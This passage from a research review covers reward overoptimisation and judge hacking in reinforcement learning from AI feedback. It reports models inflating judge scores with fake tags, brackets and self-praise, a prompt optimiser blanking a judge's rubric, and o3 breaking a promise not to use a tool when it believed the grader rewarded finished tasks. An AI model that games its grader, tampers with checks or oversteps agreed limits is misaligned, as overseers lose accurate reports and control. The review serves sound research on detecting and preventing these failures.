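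Sonnet's selections resemble the first case. The expert comparison of research questions and the weak correlations in the execution study suggest that an untested judge could easily be closer to the second. Sonnet's instructions came from an optimiser scored on hypotheses that were both true and surprising, although its measure of surprise was flawed. The researchers then compared Sonnet's selections with random ones. A laboratory can make the same comparison by also testing a few randomly chosen ideas that the filter rejected.

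The case for using judged novelty as a training reward is weaker. The execution study suggests training a model on past results to predict which ideas will work, then using it either to rank ideas or as a reward. The generator cannot adapt to the predictor's mistakes if the predictor only ranks a fixed set of ideas. Using the predictor as a reward would teach the generator to write ideas the predictor overrates, even if a laboratory later tested every idea that passed.

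## What happens as optimisation against an AI judge increases

Training against a judge usually helps at first, because the judge is right more often than it is wrong. With more training, the system may start to gain reward mainly from the judge's mistakes. *Overoptimisation* means optimising a proxy reward past the point where the intended outcome starts to get worse. Researchers have measured it mostly in language models, where each answer gets a single score and a stronger model's scores can be treated as the true ones. Much of the recent work concerns *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, in which the reward comes from a model's judgements instead of a person's. SENSEI and Motif apply the same method to robots and games.

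### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the classic measurements in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of the labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. In SENSEI's terms, the gold model is the judge and the proxy is the reward model. The experiment therefore measures how the reward model's scores diverge from the judge's under optimisation, and leaves out any difference between the judge and people.

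They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far each method had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y written by the new policy

Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the new and starting policies give to answer y. If a policy drops half its old answers and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change, so the researchers used its square root, d, as the distance.

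The gain in the gold score followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In both, α sets how quickly the score rises at first and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, with scores measured in standard deviations. The gain then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 and corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a distance of 3.16 and a gain of only 0.66, even though the chosen answer's proxy score is higher.

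Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when tested for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

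### What later work adds to the curves

Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4's verdicts are used in place of the true score. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Penalising long answers didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

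The 2022 experiments gave no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws is, on average, about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and the divergence of best-of-N sampling is roughly ln N. This explains why the gain at first grows with the square root of the divergence. But a policy can only pick out good answers if the comparisons contain information about them. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they prove that

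gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The divergence a designer allows should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with √(ln M), even when random noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The bound gives only the point where further gains must stop, not how far the score will fall if optimisation continues, and it doesn't cover a judge whose errors are systematic.

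### Language models as the source of reward

These experiments treated the gold model's scores as the truth. Newer ones use a language-model judge as the reward and check its scores against correct answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge was given the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. Its scores rose sharply, while accuracy on the test problems peaked early and then fell. The model had begun to get undeserved high scores by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags.

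That judge only had to compare two answers, but many judges have nothing to compare an answer with. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used the same kind of problem but gave each judge only the question and the proposed solution. The reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was right. Across 12 pairings of a policy and a judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The judges accepted more answers in every pairing where Wang recorded acceptance. With a one-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 62 per cent to practically all of them, while accuracy fell from 33 per cent to 2 per cent.

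Many of the accepted answers were fluently written but contained ordinary mistakes. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted one answer in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Unlike in the 2022 curves, there was no clear rise before the fall. Wang therefore repeated the training with correctness as the reward. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 5.4 points, so training against the judge had prevented a gain that was possible. The smaller one improved by 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from no change, so its flat accuracy under the better judges may have been due more to the short training than to the judges.

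A real judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell which of them the model being trained is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known bias. In its system, CHERRL, one judge scores answers against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A second judge adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a particular irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two sets of tasks with four biases each, and it learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. On a benchmark of medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without an added bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

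In the instruction-following runs, the model began exploiting the judge's preference for certain words at step 116, for a certain format at step 301, and for self-praise at step 478. This order matches how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. The favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failures, so rewarding success also made those words more common. Self-praise was more common in failures, so training at first discouraged it. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a policy finds biases linked to real quality soonest.

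### Predicting the first exploit

A designer could test a judge for flaws before training, but the list may be long. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes mark as correct, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". A policy can learn to use one only if it sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates:

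exposure = answers per training step × how often the policy writes the string × how often the judge accepts it

Each step used 256 answers. If the policy writes a string in 2 per cent of answers and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, the string's exposure (the expected number of acceptances per step) is about 3.1. A string that the policy writes in 0.5 per cent of answers has an exposure of about 1.2, even if the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time. The policy is therefore likely to exploit the first string before the second, although the second is the judge's worse flaw.

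The unmodified policy almost never wrote such strings (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers mixed them into its earlier training at different rates. They then ran 36 training runs with seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of them, and each time the string with the highest exposure took hold first. Choosing the string the judge accepted most often would have been right in 6 of those 12 runs, and choosing the string the policy wrote most often would have been right in 2. In six more runs, with only two strings mixed in, the exposure scores correctly predicted which string would take hold and roughly when.

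Every case of exploitation involved hard problems. As in DIVER, the training algorithm scores each answer relative to its group of eight answers. An exploit scores about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but about 0.5 if it is one of six accepted answers. Exploits therefore score highest on problems where honest attempts usually fail.

Without the added strings, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps, so the experiment doesn't show which flaws would emerge naturally over a longer run. Exposure describes the policy only at the start of training, and in several runs a string that the judge accepted more readily eventually overtook the string that had led at first.

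### Does a better judge close the gap?

Klissarov and colleagues trained Motif's agent to reach the third level of the dungeon in *NetHack*, using versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters as the judge. The agent succeeded more often with a larger judge. Success meant reaching that level in the game, so the agent improved at the task and didn't just earn a higher reward. But the agent also received the task reward, and the comparison doesn't show whether a larger judge is harder to exploit.

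Wang's results bear on that more directly. They measure how much of the judge's remaining room for error the training used up:

fooled fraction = (final rate of accepting wrong answers − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

With the smaller policy, the fooled fraction eventually reached 98 per cent for a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters, 82 per cent for one with 3 billion, and 37 per cent for one with 7 billion. Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less during it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between this ability and the fooled fraction.

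Upgrading the judge appears to help even when the policy is upgraded too. Wang tested whether only the gap between their abilities matters by comparing pairings with different gaps. The smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge had a wider gap in the judge's favour than the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge, so if only the gap mattered, it should have taken at least as long to fool its judge. Instead, it reached a fooled fraction of one half after about 26 steps, against 90 for the other pairing. A second comparison gave a result in the same direction. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies did not overoptimise more, which also counts against the idea that only the gap matters.

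This evidence comes mostly from judges at least as large as the policy. Wang included one smaller judge and found no sign that the gap between judge and policy had an effect, but that judge could solve about as many of the problems as the policy could. Twelve pairings were also too few to separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of the gap statistically. These experiments hardly test the more worrying case, in which the policy becomes clearly more capable than its judge.

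Size and accuracy are only rough guides to how well a judge resists exploitation. Wang's three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters came from different model families, and their fooled fractions ranged from 37 to 85 per cent. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 97.9 per cent accurate on the policy's ordinary answers with one that was 93.3 per cent accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63 per cent of problems, against 13 per cent for the other. The accuracy test didn't reveal this weakness because ordinary answers almost never consist of a lone bracket.

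Some divergence occurs even when the judge makes no errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that beat its starting version when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the answers without it. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual drift and irrelevance, so applying it correctly could still favour the worse answer. Hovering beside the chest doesn't require a judging error either. Motif's agent learned to hallucinate the Oracle character even with the 70-billion-parameter judge, the best of the three.

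There is good evidence that a better judge reduces one source of error. But a better judge can't correct an incomplete question, a faulty test of success or a reward that an agent can collect by standing still.

### What each countermeasure assumes

The most common countermeasure is a *KL penalty*, which subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy. The rationale is that the judge is reliable near the starting policy and less reliable further away. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

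The right divergence limit also depends on the judge. In Wang's comparison, the policy trained against the 3-billion judge reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 at a divergence of between 5 and 7. The policy trained against the 7-billion judge reached the same fraction at between 13 and 16, in the two runs where this was recorded. A limit of 10 would have stopped the second policy before it reached that fraction, but not the first.

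*Gradient regularisation* subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared size from the reward. The gradient measures how steeply the reward changes when the policy's parameters change slightly, so training favours policies that would earn about the same reward after a small change. The method does not limit how far the policy can move. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to be narrow peaks, where a slightly different bracket or tag would lose the reward. If two nearly identical answers get very different scores, and true quality changes smoothly, at least one score must be wrong. The researchers compared the two methods on GSM8K, with either a judge or a fixed rule supplying the reward. The figures are accuracy on test problems.

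| Policy and reward | Neither method | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, rule | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger model had scored 37.5 per cent before training, so unrestricted training against the judge almost destroyed its ability to answer. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, but it limited the smaller model's gains when the reward was reliable. Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but it fell well short of the rule-based result when a judge supplied the reward. The smaller model's figures are averages of three runs, and the larger model's appear to come from one run each. Gradient regularisation would fail if an exploit were a broad plateau rather than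 a narrow peak, because training would favour the exploit. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not observe it.

A designer can also retrain the reward model on the policy's current behaviour, as ONI does. This assumes that the labeller judges the new behaviour correctly. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd ln k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds instead of one. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. By the same formula, new rounds would not reduce the losses already included in α, such as those from random noise in the labels.

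Other methods make the reward less predictable or repair it in advance. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes several, including averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models, which helps only if the models make different mistakes. Its own method repairs faults in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each step, so the rubric varies during training. Neither ensembles nor dropout would help if every model or criterion overlooks the same quality.

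Stopping training early requires the fewest assumptions about how a policy cheats, but it requires a measure the designer trusts. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs, using an incomplete set of tests as the reward. The model's pass rate on those tests reached 86 per cent. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49 per cent near step 100, then fell to 12 per cent. Someone tracking the complete tests could have stopped training near the peak and kept that version of the model.

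Where no complete test exists, a second judge can substitute for one. *Rubric Dropout* checks the policy every 20 steps on unfamiliar tasks, with a stronger judge from a different model family, and tracks how often the training judge approves something the stronger one rejects. This works only as far as the two judges have different weaknesses. In CHERRL, some models had clearly got worse at the tasks they trained on, yet their scores barely fell on a general benchmark that also uses a language-model judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewarded the same habits as the training judge.

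The system being optimised must also be unable to manipulate the trusted measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automated systems that repeatedly rewrite prompts to raise a score. In an early prototype, the rewriting system replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. This default happened to be closer to the reference ratings on average than the judge's earlier ratings, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Wahi's later design lets fixed mechanical checks overrule the judge, keeps some test cases hidden, and adds cases that no honest system could pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Fixed checks can only catch failures that somebody has thought of and can define exactly.

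### Learning what the grader wants

In the cases so far, a policy could exploit its judge by repeating what had earned reward, without representing that a judge existed. A language model may also learn to work out what its grader will reward and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because a model that aims to satisfy its grader and one that aims to do the task act alike whenever the grader rewards the task.

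To separate the two, the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents written like news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards one behaviour and the developer prefers another, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, defines the *grader gap* as the difference between the two copies in how often they show the first behaviour. If the documents only made that behaviour more noticeable, both copies would change in the same way and the gap would stay near zero.

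They applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. At one point in training, the model broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. By a late stage the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

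Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend varied in strength between tests and comes from a single training run. A separate comparison suggests that this tendency is linked to reward hacking. The average grader gap was 86 points in a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

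Beigi and colleagues found signs of a similar skill before cheating became common. During training, their programming model first got better at telling whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and then at explaining how to exploit the difference. When the researchers switched to a reward based on the complete tests, the cheating largely stopped but the skill remained, and the cheating quickly returned when they restored the faulty reward.

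These results weaken the case for early stopping as a safeguard for capable language models. A model that behaves well because it infers that it is being graded on a trusted measure can score highly on that measure and behave differently elsewhere.

### What should carry over to exploration

SENSEI and Motif train their reward models with the same pairwise formula as the language-model studies, so the findings about that step should largely apply to them. A reward model trained on too few or too narrow comparisons should fail sooner as the agent moves away from the recordings used in training. If the data law holds for images, adding more pairs of the same kind to SENSEI's data would improve the reward model only slowly. SENSEI's oracle did better with more varied recordings, which is consistent with this, but nobody has tested the law in that setting.

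The idea behind exposure should carry over as well, since an agent can only learn to exploit an overrated state that it sometimes reaches. But measuring exposure at the start would be less useful, because an exploring agent acts almost randomly at first, and a state it never reaches then may become common later. Motif's agent found the hallucination trick only after the interestingness reward had taught it to survive for thousands of steps.

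The curves themselves are less likely to transfer. A language model usually starts with sensible answers, so its distance from the starting policy gives some indication of risk. SENSEI's agent starts with random behaviour, so a penalty for moving away from it would mostly stop the agent from learning. A KL penalty makes more sense for a robot that already has a competent policy. The language-model experiments also give one score to each finished answer, so they contain nothing like hovering. The SENSEI, Motif and OMNI experiments weren't designed to find the point where more optimisation starts to reduce success.

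The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions with random variation, which describes a robot arm better than a language model, but Ackermann and colleagues ran all their experiments on language models. Gradient regularisation might discourage an arm from holding one precise position that the reward model scores too highly. It seems less likely to discourage an agent from hovering near a chest, because the agent can do this in many slightly different ways and get about the same reward from each.

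Checking against real success should transfer most easily where tests of success exist, as in SENSEI's desk environment. Refreshing the reward model is already practical in *NetHack*, but ONI's experiments measured how well the agent played, not whether new labels delayed overoptimisation. Grader-pleasing should matter least for the agents in SENSEI and Motif. Their policies are small networks trained on images or game screens, so their behaviour cannot depend on ideas about graders learned from text. That would change if the exploring agent were a language model.
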